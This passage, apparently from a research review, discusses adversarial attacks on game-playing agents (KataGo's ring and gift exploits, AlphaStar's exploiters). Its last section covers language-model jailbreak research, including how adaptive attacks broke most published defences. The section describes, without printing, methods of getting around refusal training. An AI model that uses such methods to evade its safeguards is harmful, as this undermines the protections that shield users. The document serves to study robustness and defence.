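| May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
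| Nine rounds of retraining | 512 | Ring (new attacker) | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 4,096 | Ring (final attacker) | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | Ring (final attacker) | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on ring positions for a year, but an attacker that made a different kind of ring still won most games against it at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker and from the gift attack to the training. Another attacker then beat the May 2024 network with a ring that was larger and more oblong than the original. At 65,536 visits, it won twice as often as the earlier attacker had against the December network. The two attackers had trained differently, so this difference doesn't mean the extra training made KataGo weaker.

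The defence had some effect, since none of the new attackers matched the original's 97% win rate against an undefended network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the training didn't teach KataGo the general rule that a ring is in danger if the stones around it can't be cut off in time.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu explained why that may be so hard. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and can contain a group that is alive, dead or undecided. These and other features combine into an enormous number of situations. An attacker can win by finding just one that KataGo misjudges, and its training then gives it little incentive to find others, so each attack gives the developer examples of only one or two mistakes out of a great many.

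### The gift attack

The attacker that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, so superko forbids it, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This attack doesn't use a ring. Tseng and colleagues started the attacker's training from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to make rings, to encourage exploration.

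KataGo had trained under different versions of superko from the start, and its network receives the current version as an input. But Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change with the version. He thinks this is because the choice of rule makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. The same shape also turns up fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless.

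This seems to me the most instructive failure for anyone choosing what to vary.

Wu trained KataGo under different versions of the rule that the attack depends on, but training hardly ever reached positions where the rule affected the result. A count of the rule sets used in training would have shown full coverage despite this gap.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original attacker. In each of nine rounds, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained a new attacker against the improved network.

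The network learned each defence quickly, and with 256 visits it soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. The final network could also beat all the previous attackers. But the last attacker, trained after the network was finished, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Tests against only the earlier attackers would have wrongly suggested that the network was nearly safe.

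That attacker had been through all nine rounds, so the researchers also trained one that had never played the intermediate networks. It started from the same early version as the gift attacker but learned to make rings instead. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the network. It learned to win most games at 256 visits sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. More search worked much better against this attacker, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

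All the attackers in the nine rounds made rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against every version equally easily, but each version was partly a new problem for the network. Adding known failures to training extended its coverage to similar cases, but not far enough to include the next variation.

The retraining also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the original network beat the retrained one in 66% of games.

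Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but producing them would have to take less computing. Quality-diversity search is one candidate for this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that MADRID, the search that found faults in a football agent, doesn't have to train an attacker.

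Fresh attackers are needed outside Go too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained agents with six defences and tried 432 versions of one attack method on them. The attack settings that worked best against one defence were generally not the best against another. The study therefore tested each agent against more than 2,300 learned attackers, while some earlier studies had used as few as 30.

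### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu had suspected that this made rings hard to recognise. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players when it used 32,768 visits per move.

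The original attacker, which had not played the transformer before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but striking for an attacker that loses to amateurs. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table overstates the compute needed to adapt the attacker because it includes all the original attacker's training. The adaptation took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

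So convolution isn't the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining explanation, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the player does may give it little reason to explore. They mention PSRO and other population methods as possible remedies but didn't test them. In Laser Tag, training against a population of 80 opponents had only delayed Czempin and Gleave's attackers.

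### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. Its training site had recorded about 95 million self-play games by July 2026 and added strong new networks that March and April. That summer, KataGo also released a transformer-based network design, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes as significantly stronger at analysis. None of these pages reports a test against newly trained attackers, so how well the current networks would hold up is an open question. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer experiment gives little reason to think that the new design alone would solve the problem.

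In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by playing solidly and avoiding fights. That is ordinary good play with a head start, so the result is a separate matter from attacks trained against the finished agent.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar's developers put attackers into the training process itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their league had three kinds of learner:

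- Main agents are the ones the developers want to make strong. They play against themselves and against stored members of the league, and they meet the opponents they find difficult more often.
- Main exploiters train to beat the current main agents.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The league stores frozen copies of all three types of agent, so the main agents keep training against old exploits. After a main exploiter is stored, it restarts from a network trained to imitate human players, so it may find a new exploit. Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters.

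An exploiter earns its reward by winning, not by being different from other exploiters. Variety arises because the main agents learn to handle each exploit, so the next exploiter has to find another. AlphaStar also encouraged variety more directly, by rewarding agents for following strategies sampled from human games.

The researchers compared leagues with different members in a simplified setup with one map and one match-up. Adding exploiters, which are opponents trained to find weaknesses, to a league of main agents raised the main agents' ratings and improved the league's results against the other leagues. This is good evidence that exploiters are useful, but adding them also adds learners, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

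The comparison doesn't include an attacker trained after the league had finished. The finished agents reached grandmaster level in online matches, but their human opponents couldn't practise for millions of games against a frozen copy. KataGo had also beaten every ordinary opponent before Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that could defeat it.

Lauffer and colleagues did run that kind of test in STORM, a much smaller game. They trained agents alongside adversaries that had to obey their rationality constraint, then froze the agents and trained new attackers against them. These agents held up better than those trained by other methods. Without the constraint, adversarial training failed because the agents sabotaged themselves.

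### Language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for inputs that get around the refusals. Safety training often includes examples of such attacks. As in Go, it is harder to protect the model against kinds of attack that the examples don't cover.

Training against a single kind of attack doesn't seem to be enough. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a model against one type of automated attack. The model became very resistant to that type, but some other types still succeeded much more often. The researchers suggested that general protection might require training against several different attacks.

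*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used MAP-Elites to supply that variety, sorting attacks in a grid by type of harm and style of attack. Training a model on the attacks it found made the model much more resistant, even to a new run of the same search, though that run still found some attacks that worked. Because the new run used the same grid, this is weak evidence about resistance to kinds of attack the grid didn't distinguish.

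*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) looked more directly at attacks left out of training. It analysed dozens of papers on attacks and found that most new attacks can be described as combinations of techniques from older ones. Models trained on many different combinations of these techniques became substantially more resistant to attacks they had not seen. Covering more techniques helped in a way that more examples alone did not. If new attacks usually recombine old techniques, varied training should protect a language model better than varied rules and openings protected KataGo from rings.

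However, the attacks in that test came from existing methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each finished defence. They tested 12 defences, including some based on training, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The result shows that a low success rate for existing attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who can study the finished model. It doesn't show that variety is useless, because not all of the defences were trained on varied attacks.
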